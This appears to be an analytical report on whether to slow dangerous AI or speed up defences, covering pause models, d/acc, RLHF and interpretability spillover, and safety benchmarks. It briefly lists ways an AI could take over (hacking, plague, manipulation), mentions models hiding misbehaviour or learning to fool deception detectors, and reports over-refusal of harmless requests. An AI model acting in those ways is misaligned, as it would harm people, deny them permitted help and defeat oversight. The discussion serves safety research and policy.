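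In Clancy's preferred full model, the break-even point is 0.12 per cent. He compares this with forecasts from a tournament in which 170 specialists and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions, debated long-term risks. Their answers imply that *d* is between 0.002 and 0.04 per cent, so faster science does more good than harm. That result is much less certain if science could end civilisation. The specialists put the annual risk of extinction at 140 times the superforecasters' figure. If the specialists are right, one version of the model implies that faster science is a mistake for anyone who values the long-run future at more than 100 years of present welfare.

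Faster science could still favour defence if the dangerous period is temporary. The specialists' answers imply that the annual risk of an engineered pandemic killing over 1 per cent of humanity is 0.35 per cent between 2030 and 2050, then falls to 0.05 per cent. If better science causes that fall, faster science would shorten the dangerous period. The evidence is weak, since only 14 of the specialists worked on biosecurity. Clancy also describes the opposite case, in which grants make academic biology more productive and bring bioweapons forward, while the defences come from AI companies that the grants don't affect. This raises *h* in the formula and leaves *d* unchanged.

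### How much danger to accept for growth

In other models, growth comes with danger. Jones (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, asks when society should continue rapid AI progress and when it should stop. In an earlier talk on the same problem, summarised by the Princeton Bendheim Center for Finance (2023), a planner chooses how many years to use AI, and each additional year raises both consumption and the probability of extinction. The newsletter essay *AI acceleration* reports Jones's finding that people who care a lot about risk should be very cautious, and that even infinite wealth might not justify risking extinction. The exception is AI that lengthens lives, because people would then be risking life to gain longer life.

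*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reaches a similar result for AI that raises the risk of extinction as the economy grows and does nothing to reduce it. The result depends on relative risk aversion, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If it is above 1, the planner accepts very little extinction risk, however fast AI makes the economy grow. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, a value above 1 also makes long-term survival possible, because the planner can spend money on safety. The same preferences can therefore support either stopping AI or speeding up technology as a whole, depending on whether spending can reduce the risk. The revised abstract of *The Economics of p(doom)* recommends substantial spending on AI safety research, even if catastrophe is unlikely.

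Waiting can also be useful because people learn. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, find that industries should adopt a technology gradually while its risks are still coming to light. If the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, a faster-improving technology should spread *more slowly*. Their result concerns the use of a technology, so it supports limits on release more directly than limits on training.

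In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) consider a regulator who doesn't know how much a company has learned about its technology or how far its interests differ from society's. They prove that the best worst-case policy is a cap on how far the company may scale up in each period, which the regulator revises as evidence arrives. The proof also covers a technology that can turn from harmful to safe while people work on protections. This change must be no more likely, and can be less likely, as the technology grows. But its chance depends only on time and scale, so nobody can raise it by spending money. The model can therefore justify a speed limit, but it doesn't show whether a research grant would be better.

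### What a month of delay is worth

Some protections have no clear arrival date. Alignment research, for example, may reduce the danger gradually. At the rate McAleese guessed, solving the alignment problem would take about 50 years. Under the arrival formula, it would come far too late for any hazard due this decade, and a month's delay would look worthless, even though each month reduces the risk slightly on McAleese's guess.

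Gan's model can deal with gradual protection. It applies to a pause after which development resumes along the same path, and gives the value of a month as

*v* = *mA* − *w*

Here *A* is the sum of all the monthly risks still ahead, *m* is the fraction of that risk that a month of safety research removes, and *w* is the risk of running the existing model for another month. The probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*A*). Delay is worthwhile only if *mA* is greater than *w*.

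The numbers come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In it, AI takes 18 months to go from fully automating software engineering to outperforming top experts at almost everything, with a 75 per cent chance that humans permanently lose control. This makes *A* about 1.386. With *m* at 0.086 and *w* at 0.002, a month's pause at the start is worth about 0.117, which lowers the probability of catastrophe by roughly three percentage points. The value of a pause falls as development proceeds and turns negative just before month 16, when the existing model is already dangerous and little risk remains for new research to reduce.

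These calculations are not evidence that a pause would work, because Gan chose *m* to match the forecasters' judgement that strict safety regulation, which he represents as a 12-month pause, would cut the risk from 75 to 40 per cent. Nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the chance of catastrophe. If it achieves nothing, *m* is zero and the pause only adds exposure. In the same scenario, with *m* at zero, limits on computing power that stretch the 18 months to 30 would raise the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points.

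The productivity of safety research also limits what a regulator can promise. Gan considers a cap on monthly risk of about 1.6 per cent per company and a rule that no stage of development may arrive more than a year late. If safety research is less than 57 per cent as productive as he assumes, no policy can satisfy both. Even someone who relies on delay therefore needs protective work to go reasonably fast.

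### Estimating the inputs

Gan's model represents rivals only by a fixed deadline and leaves out spillover from safety work to capabilities. Rivals' behaviour and spillover can each reverse the ranking of the levers, so applying the arrival formula to a real case requires estimating both, as well as how much the defence depends on frontier models.

An actor's counterfactual share is the part of hazard progress that is lost if the actor stops, after everyone else has responded. In the illustration, this share must be a third to close the gap without faster defence. If a developer accounts for a quarter of all progress and rivals replace half of its work, its counterfactual share is only an eighth, and stopping delays the hazard from month 24 to about month 27.

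Spillover can prevent acceleration from working at all. If every 10 per cent gained on defence added 3 per cent to hazard speed, the required speed-up would be 91 per cent. If it added about 6.7 per cent, the hazard would still arrive first, whatever the speed-up.

Slowing AI achieves less when defence work also depends on frontier models. When hazard work slows by a third, the gap narrows only if defence work slows by less than a quarter. Building vaccine plants would easily meet this condition, but a security team that uses the newest models to find software flaws might not.

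The amounts of remaining work are also hard to estimate. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, define a gap between what AI systems can do and society's capacity to control them, but warn that neither has an agreed measure. Counting in months at least gives a common unit, though someone still has to decide what counts as arrival.

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose collecting data that would help estimate the speeds. Companies could survey their staff on how much AI helps safety teams compared with other teams, test the difference in controlled trials, and report confidentially how they divide their computing power. They warn that safety research may be harder to accelerate than capabilities research, because success is harder to measure when a model may hide its misbehaviour. If automation doubled the speed of hazard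 work in the illustration, defence work would have to become 50 per cent faster to keep the gap at −12 months, and the year without protection would begin in month 12 instead of month 24.

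## Speeding up protective technologies: what works and what limits it

To speed up a defence, people have to shorten its slowest stage, which is often not the research. In the earlier illustration, the defence was 36 months away and the hazard 24. Suppose research takes 12 of those 36 months, and trials, production and installation take the other 24. If AI made the research ten times faster, the defence would arrive in month 25, still after the hazard. Halving the later stages instead would bring it forward to month 24, the same month as the hazard.

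Funders, governments and AI companies have four main ways to save time. The most familiar is the research grant, which pays for work that no customer would fund yet. Sandberg expects extra money to matter most in neglected fields, because early studies teach researchers a lot and later ones take more effort per result. Crash programmes can save more time. The Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme probably brought their technologies forward by a decade or more, but Sandberg considers them poor models because arms races drove them and each used a noticeable share of a superpower's budget.

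A purchase commitment is a promise to buy a product that meets a stated standard, made before the product exists or before anyone makes enough of it. The promise lets a company build a factory without fearing that nobody will pay. In 2009, donors committed $1.5 billion to buy pneumococcal vaccines for poor countries. They topped up the price of early doses, and manufacturers agreed to cap the price of later ones. The economist Michael Kremer and two colleagues reported in 2020 that more than 150 million children had received the vaccines. Some of these vaccines were already in late trials when the donors committed, so the money probably did more for production and delivery than for invention.

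AI companies can also give defenders access to a strong model before releasing it to everyone, as some already do for finding software flaws. This gives them a head start without delaying the model's training. But a three-month head start covers only half of a repair that takes six months, and it ends sooner if a rival releases a similar model first.

Companies and governments can speed up defensive work by reserving AI models and computing power for it. This saves the most time on tasks whose results a computer can check, such as writing secure software, and much less on tasks that have to wait for clinical trials, manufacturing or construction.

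### When extra effort pays off

Sandberg gives three conditions under which technology tends to solve a human problem. The technology acts directly on the cause of the harm, people can judge its effects by criteria that few would dispute, and researchers are improving an existing, standard technical core. Entirely new tools may take too long to develop, or be too specialised to spread. The table applies these conditions to five defences.

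| Defence | Acts directly on the harm? | Agreed measure of success? | Existing technical core? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine against a known type of virus | Yes | Yes, from clinical trials | Yes |
| Air cleaning | Yes, for airborne disease | Yes for particles removed, less so for infections prevented | Yes |
| Quantum-resistant encryption | Yes | Partly, since failed attacks do not prove security | Yes |
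| AI alignment | Yes | No | Partly |
| AI tools for negotiation | Only if leaders use them | No | Yes, in language models |

A defence that fails a condition can still be valuable, but funders will find it harder to tell whether their money is bringing it closer. For example, a funder of alignment research can count papers and still not know how much of the problem remains.

Solar power is Sandberg's example of successful acceleration. Governments and companies supported it for decades as a substitute for fossil fuels while it was too expensive to compete. The price of a solar module has fallen by about 20 per cent with every doubling of the total volume shipped. If total shipments grow from *Q*₀ to *Q*, the price is multiplied by (*Q*/*Q*₀)^−0.32. Three doublings roughly halve the price, and ten cut it to about 11 per cent of the original. Cheaper modules attract more buyers, whose purchases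 lower the price again, so an early subsidy also helps people who buy much later.

Sandberg describes this pattern as fairly typical of industry, so it should apply to defences that factories make in large numbers, such as air filters and virus tests. It is less relevant to replacing the encryption in thousands of different old machines, because each type may need its own engineering work. Even where the pattern holds, each 20 per cent fall takes twice as much new production as the last, so a defence that needs several doublings can still arrive too late.

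### Defensive acceleration

In November 2023, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposed a version of differential technological development that he called d/acc. His follow-up, *d/acc* (2025), spells the name out as "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". He wants people to speed up technologies that favour defence over attack without giving more power to central authorities. A vaccine that any hospital could make from public instructions would fit the idea, but a system that recorded everyone's movements would not, even if it prevented as many attacks.

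Buterin justifies the second condition by arguing that democratic and liberal societies do best when defence is easy. When it is hard, he expects constant conflict, followed by rule by whoever is strongest. He also thinks central authorities can create risks, citing how long the World Health Organization took to acknowledge that Covid-19 spreads through the air.

His 2023 essay sorts defences into physical, biological, cyber and information defence. The last two differ in how easily people can agree on who the attacker is. Almost everyone agrees that someone who empties a stranger's bank account is an attacker, but people often disagree about which of two political posts is misinformation. By Sandberg's second condition, cyber defence should therefore be easier to speed up than information defence.

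Decentralised defences can be hard to fund, because a company earns little from a design that anyone may copy. Buterin's proposed remedy, "deep funding", aims to help donors choose between such projects. People are bad at judging the total value of a project. In one study he cites, people offered about $80 to save birds whether the number of birds was 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000. Deep funding instead asks jurors which of two projects contributed more to a third, then uses competing AI models to extend their judgements to many more projects. This could direct money to unglamorous components that other projects rely on, but it would not shorten steps such as clinical trials.

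Buterin found the criticism from people in AI safety most compelling. They said that building defences would be enough if strong AI were fifty years away, but that human-level AI might be three years off and superintelligence three years after that. On that timeline, they argued, the world would also have to slow the dangerous technology. Buterin admitted that his first essay had offered no specific strategy for doing so, and his second essay proposes two.

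He would start with legal liability for the users of AI and the companies that develop it or offer it as a service. He suggests extending it to the owners of any equipment that an AI takes over while causing a catastrophe. This would speed up the deployment of defences, because a laboratory or power company that might have to pay for the damage would have a reason to install protections that already exist.

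If liability were too weak, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for one or two years at a critical moment. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless they received new digital signatures every week from three international bodies. The signatures would work for all chips or none, so nobody could secretly exempt a military's chips.

The square-root rule from Gan's scenario gives a rough estimate of the time this would gain. A 90 per cent cut in computing power would slow research to about 32 per cent of its normal speed, and a 99 per cent cut would slow it to 10 per cent. One or two years of restriction would delay the hazard by 8 to 22 months. That might close the 12-month gap in the illustration if work on the defence continued at full speed despite the cut.

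Buterin calls liability and the hardware pause stopgaps. His rule of thumb is that a laptop will probably be able to do in five years what a supercomputer can do now. Defences therefore have to be in place before the restrictions stop working. He thinks a year of emergency effort could achieve as much as a hundred years of complacency. He offers no evidence for that ratio, and trials and factories are unlikely to speed up a hundredfold.

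His optimism about the time available is also harder to justify now. When he wrote *My response to AI 2027* (2025), about a scenario in which superhuman AI arrives in 2027, the length of task that AI could complete alone was doubling about every seven months. At that rate, it would reach the length of a whole human career in the mid-2030s. At the 3.6-month doubling time that METR now reports, the same growth would take about half as long.

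### AI tools for the largest risks

Forethought's programme applies a similar idea to software. In *AI Tools for Existential Security*, Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt (2025) divide the applications they want to speed up into three groups. Epistemic tools help people understand what is happening, coordination tools help them reach and keep agreements, and risk-targeted tools each deal with a particular danger. Automated negotiation, a coordination tool, might help companies or countries find an alternative to racing each other.

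Automated alignment research is Forethought's clearest example of a tool that could change which technologies arrive first. Bringing alignment up to the necessary standard in time might be practically impossible without it, but with it the remaining problem might be supplying enough computing power. As a modest first step, Forethought also suggests preparing the datasets and supporting software that AI systems will need for these jobs.

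Besides displacing commercial investment, such work can fail because later AI makes the same tool at almost no cost. The underlying technology may also change so much that the tool becomes useless, as happened to older translation software when deep learning replaced it. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt therefore look for speed-ups that come at a crucial moment or that last because each advance makes the next one easier. They prefer good datasets, which can stay useful through several generations of models, to software built around one model.

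This advice is sensible, but it makes success hard to verify. A fraud detector can be tested on past fraud, but there is no similar test of whether a negotiation tool would persuade two governments to stop racing, and both governments would have to trust the tool first. Tools for alignment research are easier to justify because their developers can also use them, though those developers still need a way to check the research the tools produce.

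### Biological defences

Detecting a pathogen early, keeping it out of the air people breathe, and vaccinating people can all limit an outbreak. Early detection gives the other defences time to work. If cases double every five days, finding an outbreak 15 days sooner means facing an eighth as many cases. Monitoring sewage can reveal infections before many people see a doctor, but the warning helps only if health authorities are ready to act on it.

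Buterin imagines an outbreak in 2042 in which pocket devices detect the virus in the air. About 60 per cent of people wear masks when the device sounds and stay at home if they test positive. Together with widespread air filtering, this is enough to end the outbreak within two months.

Filtering the air could allow partial precautions to stop an outbreak. Suppose each infected person would normally infect three others, and cleaner air halves this to 1.5. If 60 per cent of people take precautions, those precautions must cut their transmission by about 56 per cent to bring the average below one, so that the outbreak shrinks. Without cleaner air, even perfect precautions by 60 per cent of people would leave the average at 1.2, and the outbreak would keep growing.

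Air cleaning also works against viruses that nobody has identified, so it can be in place before the hazard exists. It requires little invention, since high-efficiency filters date from the 1940s. The remaining work is to buy, install and maintain them in schools, offices and hospitals. Purchase commitments and building rules would probably speed this up more than further laboratory research would.

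The invention stage can be very short for vaccines. Moderna settled on the design of its Covid-19 vaccine within days of the virus's genetic sequence becoming public in January 2020. American regulators authorised it in December, after trials and while factories were still increasing production. At the end of 2021, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a first dose of any Covid-19 vaccine. Using AI to design the vaccine faster would have saved a few days, but getting first doses to even that share of people in the poorest countries took nearly two years.

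Some of the slow work can be done before an outbreak. Sandberg suggests universal vaccines, which would each protect against a whole class of pathogens. Researchers could run much of the testing in advance, although a vaccine would still need to work against the particular virus that appeared. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international vaccine funder, wants to have a vaccine ready for initial authorisation and large-scale manufacture within 100 days of identifying a new threat. It sought $3.5 billion for its work from 2022 to 2026, or about $700 million a year.

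Governments can also cut funding. In August 2025, the US health department announced that it was winding down 22 projects, worth nearly $500 million, on mRNA vaccines, the type that Moderna makes. Private donors can fill only some gaps. Buterin's 2023 essay describes Balvi, a fund set up after an accidental windfall of cryptocurrency, which pays for open-source work on vaccines, tests and early detection. Such a fund can support an unusual idea quickly, but it can't buy vaccines for a continent or order schools to change their ventilation.

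### Quantum-resistant encryption

In a rare case from computer security, people saw a hazard coming decades ahead and agreed on what the defence had to do. In 1994, the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could break the public-key encryption that protects most internet traffic. Sandberg cites the effort to replace this encryption before such computers exist as a clear example of differential technology development.

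The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked cryptographers for replacements in 2016 and published the first three standards in August 2024. Two of them, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, rely on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Certain problems about these grids seem hard even for a quantum computer. ML-KEM lets two computers agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA creates digital signatures, which prove who sent a message or published software.

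Deployment has been uneven since then. In October 2025 the internet company Cloudflare reported that quantum-resistant key agreement protected more than half of the human web traffic reaching its network. Browser makers and large web companies could do this through software updates. The move to quantum-resistant signatures had hardly begun, and old industrial equipment is harder to update than a browser. A NIST draft from November 2024 gave organisations until 2035 to stop using the vulnerable methods altogether.

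For secrets, the deadline is earlier than the arrival of the quantum computer, because an attacker can record encrypted messages today and decrypt them later. Michele Mosca, a quantum computing researcher, expressed this as a simple inequality. If data must stay secret for *s* years, the switch takes *m* years and the quantum computer arrives in *q* years, then some secrets will be exposed whenever

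*s* + *m* > *q*

Suppose a hospital's medical records must stay secret for 10 years, the switch takes 5 years and the quantum computer arrives in 12. Any record sent from year 2 onwards will still be sensitive when the computer arrives, so the hospital needs to finish switching by year 2. Finishing in year 4 rather than year 5 still protects one more year of records, but nothing can protect the copies that attackers have already made. Signatures mostly have a later deadline, because attackers can't forge them until they have a quantum computer.

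Nobody has proved that the lattice problems are hard, so cryptographers could still discover an attack on the new standards. That is a poor reason to delay the switch, because a large enough quantum computer running Shor's algorithm would break the older encryption.

But it is a good reason to have a second defence based on different mathematics. Many early deployments combine an old method with a lattice method, so an attacker has to break both. This protects against a weakness in the lattice method that an ordinary computer could exploit, but a quantum computer powerful enough to break the lattice method would probably break the old one too. The third of NIST's 2024 standards creates signatures without lattices, and in 2025 NIST chose a backup for key agreement that doesn't use them either.

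The replacement encryption standards already exist, so the way to get this protection earlier is to install them sooner. Engineers, equipment budgets and an earlier deadline would help far more than additional grants for inventing encryption.

### Whether defence has to succeed everywhere

Encryption and air cleaning each protect against some attacks, but an attacker can choose a different kind. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, argue that defensive acceleration would have to work in every relevant domain to make widespread access to powerful AI safe. They call this "a very strong requirement" and doubt that defenders can meet it, particularly against biological weapons, which they expect to be much easier to make than to stop. Threats of retaliation would not help against terrorists who are willing to die. Barnett and Scher both work at the Machine Intelligence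 Research Institute, which favours building the means to halt frontier AI.

The requirement becomes harder to meet as the number of dangers grows. If there were five independent dangers and a 90 per cent chance of a sufficient defence against each, the chance of being protected against all five would be 59 per cent. Attackers would also look for the weakest defence, so better computer security could lead some to turn to biology.

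Buterin has replied in an interview that it isn't by itself a failure if attackers have the advantage in one domain. This is plausible when an attack needs several steps. Someone who wants to start a pandemic has to learn what to make, obtain the materials, produce the pathogen and release it, and a defence that reliably stops any one of these steps stops that attack. For example, companies that sell synthetic DNA can screen orders for dangerous sequences, though Sandberg notes that they will need to do more than compare orders with a list of known pathogens. Barnett and Scher accept that monitoring DNA synthesis could reduce some biological risks at small cost, and that defensive acceleration may avoid some risks in practice.

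So the objection is strongest against relying on defences alone in a world where anyone can have any AI model, and much weaker as a reason not to build defences at all. A vaccine that halves pandemic deaths is worth having even if it does nothing about cyberattacks.

Loss of control is harder to defend against in this way. Buterin lists three ways an AI could take over: hacking computers, creating a plague and manipulating people. Each has a matching defence, but a system more capable than its opponents might combine these methods or find another. Barnett and Scher think making AI safe could take decades of research, and want to halt frontier development in the meantime. Buterin also wants the ability to stop most AI computing, but would use it for only a year or two while people finished the defences.

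## Whether protective work also speeds up the hazard

Some work that is meant to reduce the risk from AI also brings the danger closer. In the earlier illustration, even mild spillover raised the speed-up that defence work needed from 50 to 59 per cent. Spillover can happen by three routes:

- A safety method makes models more useful, so they attract more investment.
- An insight into how models work helps engineers design better ones.
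- A defensive tool also works for attackers.

Secrecy can limit the harm from an insight or a tool, but it does little to limit investment, because a company can still use a secret safety method to improve its own products.

Chan and colleagues note that an AI system that finds software vulnerabilities is useful both to people who want to repair them and to people who want to break in. Its overall effect on defence depends on whether defenders can use it widely before attackers get it.

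Alignment methods can have the same problem. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that techniques for controlling a model's behaviour in detail may also help malicious people control it. It recommends that alignment papers briefly assess this risk, and that researchers look for ways to prevent an AI takeover without giving anyone such fine control. *Position* (2026) warns that censors could use alignment methods, but opposes stopping the research, partly because safeguards also hinder criminals and terrorists.

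### Learning from human feedback

The best-known dispute about spillover is about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and developers train the first model to give answers that the second rates highly. Safety researchers at OpenAI did much of the early work, starting in 2017. OpenAI later used the method in ChatGPT, which had an estimated 100 million monthly users two months after its release in November 2022.

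Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, defended his part in this work. Before 2017, most researchers he talked to thought that training AI on expensive human judgements was impractical, so they had little interest in how it might go wrong. He wanted to get a basic version working so people could move on to harder problems, such as supervising AI systems whose work humans cannot easily check.

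Critics argued that RLHF made AI more profitable and so hastened dangerous capabilities. Christiano thought this effect was small, because training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well, and companies would have adopted RLHF anyway once it mattered commercially. He guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a per cent between 2017 and 2020, bringing powerful AI forward by a few days.

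Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where the post appeared, thought the effect was much larger. He estimated that ChatGPT had advanced AI capabilities as much as $10 billion of extra investment would have, partly by starting a race between Google and Microsoft, and he attributed at least half of that effect to RLHF. Christiano replied that ChatGPT succeeded mainly because it was easy to use and because the public hadn't noticed how good language models already were. He thought people would have found out soon anyway, probably when GPT-4 came out.

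Habryka and Christiano disagreed less once they compared numbers. Habryka put total investment in AI at $200 billion to $500 billion a year, so an extra $10 billion would be an increase of 2 to 5 per cent. Christiano could accept that, and estimated that the release of ChatGPT had brought powerful AI forward by one to four weeks. Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks, because he expected the new money to be aimed more directly at advanced AI than most investment is. If RLHF deserves half the credit, it accounts for four to eight weeks of Habryka's estimate. That can't be compared directly with Christiano's estimate of a few days, which covers one person's contribution rather than the whole method.

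Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, provided some evidence a few weeks later about how much RLHF mattered, but it couldn't settle the question because it differed from ChatGPT in several respects. Habryka believed that Microsoft had trained Sydney without RLHF, and he considered it too badly behaved to be commercially viable. Others in the discussion blamed poor training, since Sydney repeated itself in ways that earlier models without RLHF did not.

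Another commenter argued that the early work on RLHF could not have been good. If others would have developed RLHF anyway, the safety researchers made no difference, and if not, they did harm by advancing capabilities. Christiano answered that doing something sooner matters even if somebody would have done it eventually, and that any harm has to be weighed against the benefits. He is right, but then it matters when the benefits came. Christiano acknowledged that most of the safety research he had hoped to build on RLHF did not work well until models were about 100 times larger than he had expected. This is a better argument against the early work than any in the dispute over ChatGPT, because safety researchers could have waited for others to develop RLHF and worked on something else in the meantime.

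### Publishing research on how models work

Interpretability research tries to explain what happens inside a neural network. It could help people detect a model that is deceiving them, but engineers can also use it to improve models. In *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, Hobbhahn and Chan (2023) looked for cases of this. They knew of no attempt to make a network more interpretable that had also made it more capable. But they found two capabilities papers whose authors confirmed that interpretability work at Anthropic had been a core motivation. That work was about "induction heads", parts of a model that continue a pattern from earlier in the text.

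*Interpretability Externalities Case Study* examines a model design called Hungry Hungry Hippos that drew on interpretability research. It concludes that the design would probably not bring advanced AI much closer, but that the episode shows a real risk of such research speeding up AI development. Parts of the design later went into Mamba, an architecture that companies including Nvidia have used in language models. Nobody knows how much later Mamba would have appeared without the interpretability work.

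Hobbhahn and Chan warn against taking comfort from interpretability's small effect on capabilities so far, since the research may not yet have been good enough to help much with anything, including safety. Lucius Bushnaq, one of the researchers they consulted, thought that reliably detecting deception might require understanding a language model well enough to write one by hand. He expected a high risk that this level of understanding would lead to large capability gains.

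Other researchers they consulted worried less about publication. Stephen Casper pointed out that many methods for making models more interpretable also make them perform worse. Neel Nanda thought that what researchers chose to work on mattered more than whether they published it, and that trying to trace every indirect effect would paralyse the field. Publishing also lets outsiders find mistakes and build on the work, and it helps new researchers get jobs.

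Hobbhahn and Chan recommend deciding case by case how widely to share a finding. A team can send a sensitive finding to a few trusted colleagues, post it on a specialist forum, release it as a preprint or present it at a conference, with each step reaching more people. They consider foundational insights the riskiest to publish, and methods that only detect something in a model less risky. Teams may still want to keep some detection tests private, so that developers can't train models to pass them without fixing the underlying problem.

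More recent work strengthens the case that interpretability research also advances capabilities. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts says that research on attention, the mechanism by which language models weigh earlier words, has led to many fundamental improvements. In *Intentional design*, the interpretability company Goodfire describes its plan to guide training by understanding what a model is learning. Its first demonstration reduces the number of false statements a model makes up, which could make the model both safer to rely on and easier to sell.

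*Don't Fight Backprop*, The Cognitive Revolution's interview with two Goodfire staff, discusses the worry that such training will teach models to fool the detector. The staff agree that the technique is immature and probably shouldn't be used on frontier models yet. If models did learn to fool the detector, the method could increase capabilities while making the detector less reliable as a safety tool.

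### What safety benchmarks measure

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested whether safety benchmarks measure anything different from general capability. They ran 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They used principal component analysis to find the single weighted combination of scores on which the models differed most. This combination accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation in scores, and they used it as each model's capability score.

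Finally, they correlated the models' ranking on capability with their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100 per cent means the two rankings are identical, and −100 per cent means one is the reverse of the other. The table gives some of the results, with every benchmark scored so that higher means safer.

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
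| QuALITY | Understands long texts (used in research on supervising AI) | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people would prefer | 78.7% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Shows less stereotyping | 28.5% |
| GCG attacks | Resists automatically generated prompts that try to bypass its safeguards | −28.4% |
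| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP biosecurity | Lacks knowledge that could help make biological weapons | −87.5% |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5 per cent with one another. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks were closely correlated with general capability. A developer could therefore train a larger model, score higher on these tests and present the result as progress on safety, which the researchers call "safetywashing".

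The choice of metric can matter as much as the subject of the test. When a well-calibrated model gives answers with 70 per cent confidence, about 70 per cent of them are correct. The Brier score, a common measure, had a 95.5 per cent correlation with accuracy, because it depends on accuracy as well as calibration. A measure of calibration error alone had a 20.1 per cent correlation with accuracy.

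The study compared different models, so it does not show whether any particular safety method makes a model more capable. For example, more capable models usually do better on TruthfulQA, but researchers could still make a model more truthful without improving its other abilities. A low correlation with general capability also doesn't prove that a benchmark measures safety well.

Two studies from 2026 support the general warning but also show how unstable such measurements can be. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) collected results from 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Rankings on tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more strongly related to capability rankings than to one another. For privacy and unsafe behaviour, the relationship with capability was strongly negative. One bias test, often the only one included in recent commercial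 model releases, tracked reasoning more closely than it tracked other bias tests.

Tests of refusal were an exception. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, so a higher refusal score may partly reflect refusing too much. Desai and colleagues also found that two benchmarks were more alike when both used an AI model to grade the answers than when both tested the same concept.

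Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, studied tests for AI agents, which use tools to carry out tasks. In one test, R-Judge, a model labels records of an agent's behaviour as safe or unsafe. A model that always answers "unsafe" scores 0.69 on the main metric, higher than five of the 21 real models. R-Judge scores had a correlation of 0.71 with a test of general knowledge when they covered both safe and unsafe records, but only 0.16 when they covered safe records alone. The correlation for safe records had been 0.85 among the first nine models.

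These results count against using a single correlation to decide which projects to fund. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) proposes a fund that would pay only for projects whose correlation with capabilities, measured by Ren and colleagues' method, is below a set limit. But that method measures benchmarks, not projects. A team could pass by choosing a convenient metric or set of models, and a useful project might fail because more capable models happen to score higher on its safety test.

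### How to judge a project

A funder or research team can assess spillover more directly by asking four questions before the work begins, and again before publishing it.

1. Would the project raise a general capability score?
2. Who else would have done the work, and when?
3. Can the team publish it safely?
4. Would it bring the defence forward by more than it brings the hazard forward?

To test whether a safety method also makes a model more capable, researchers can build two versions of the same model with equal computing power, one with the method and one without, and run both on a broad set of capability tests. This isolates the method's effect, which a comparison between different models can't do. But test scores may not reflect commercial effects. Christiano saw only a modest difference between an OpenAI model trained with RLHF and its predecessor, while Habryka thought RLHF had helped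 to attract billions of dollars. Researchers should therefore also ask whether customers would pay more for a model that uses the method.

The second question applies to benefits as well as harms. If a company would do the same work a year later, the project adds at most one year of protection and one year of spillover. Starting early is most valuable when other safety researchers can use the result immediately.

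Whether to publish protective work depends on how it could speed up the hazard. Publication makes an architectural insight available to every developer and an attack tool available to every attacker. Keeping a commercially useful safety method private may prevent rivals from copying it, but its inventor can still profit from it.

A project that brings a defence forward by *a* months and the hazard by *b* months widens the arrival gap for that defence by *a* − *b* months. But an earlier hazard leaves less time for every other defence against it, so a project can widen the gap for its own defence and still do harm overall. Suppose a project brings one defence forward by three months and the hazard by one. That defence gains two months, and each of the others loses one. If there are four equally important defences, the total change across all four is 2 − 3 = −1 month.

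The table applies the questions to four kinds of project. The answers are rough judgements, and details could change them.

| Project | Effect on general capability | Would others do it soon? | Publication | Likely balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Installing air filters in schools | None | Often not | Safe | Good |
| Test for deceptive behaviour in models | Small, unless developers train on it | Some would | Keep part of the test private | Usually good |
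| Research on why one model design learns faster | Possibly large | Yes, AI companies | Trusted colleagues first | Often bad |
| AI tool that finds software flaws | Small outside programming | Yes | Defenders first | Depends on how fast they make repairs |

Much protective work, such as work on air filters, does not meaningfully speed up the hazard. The problem is concentrated in work on AI models themselves. Even there, Christiano argues that safety research should normally contribute only a small part of total progress in capabilities, because few people do it and they aren't trying to advance capabilities. That is a reasonable starting assumption for an ordinary project, but a few exceptional findings may account for most of the contribution.

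### Sorting safety work from capabilities work

Limiting capabilities research requires answering the first question for every computing job in a company. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies log all their jobs, sort them into capabilities and non-capabilities work, and publish the totals after an independent auditor has checked them. Companies would then move computing power from capabilities research to serving customers and to safety research. In their example, a company starts with 64 per cent of its computing power in capabilities research and 4 per cent in other research.

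AI systems and people would do the sorting together. Larsen and Dean admit that "it's hard to give a crisp definition" of capabilities work and that there are many edge cases. They count a job as capabilities work if it improves capabilities at all, even if it also improves safety. This makes it harder for a company to avoid the limit by calling its ordinary research "safety".

The drawback is that useful safety work that also improves capabilities would compete with other capabilities research for the same limited share of computing power. RLHF would count as capabilities work, and so would Goodfire's method if it made models more useful. Suppose a company may spend 15 per cent of its computing power on capabilities, and these mixed safety projects need 5 per cent. Keeping them would leave 10 per cent for the research that gives the company an advantage over its rivals, so it would be tempted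 to cut the safety projects first.

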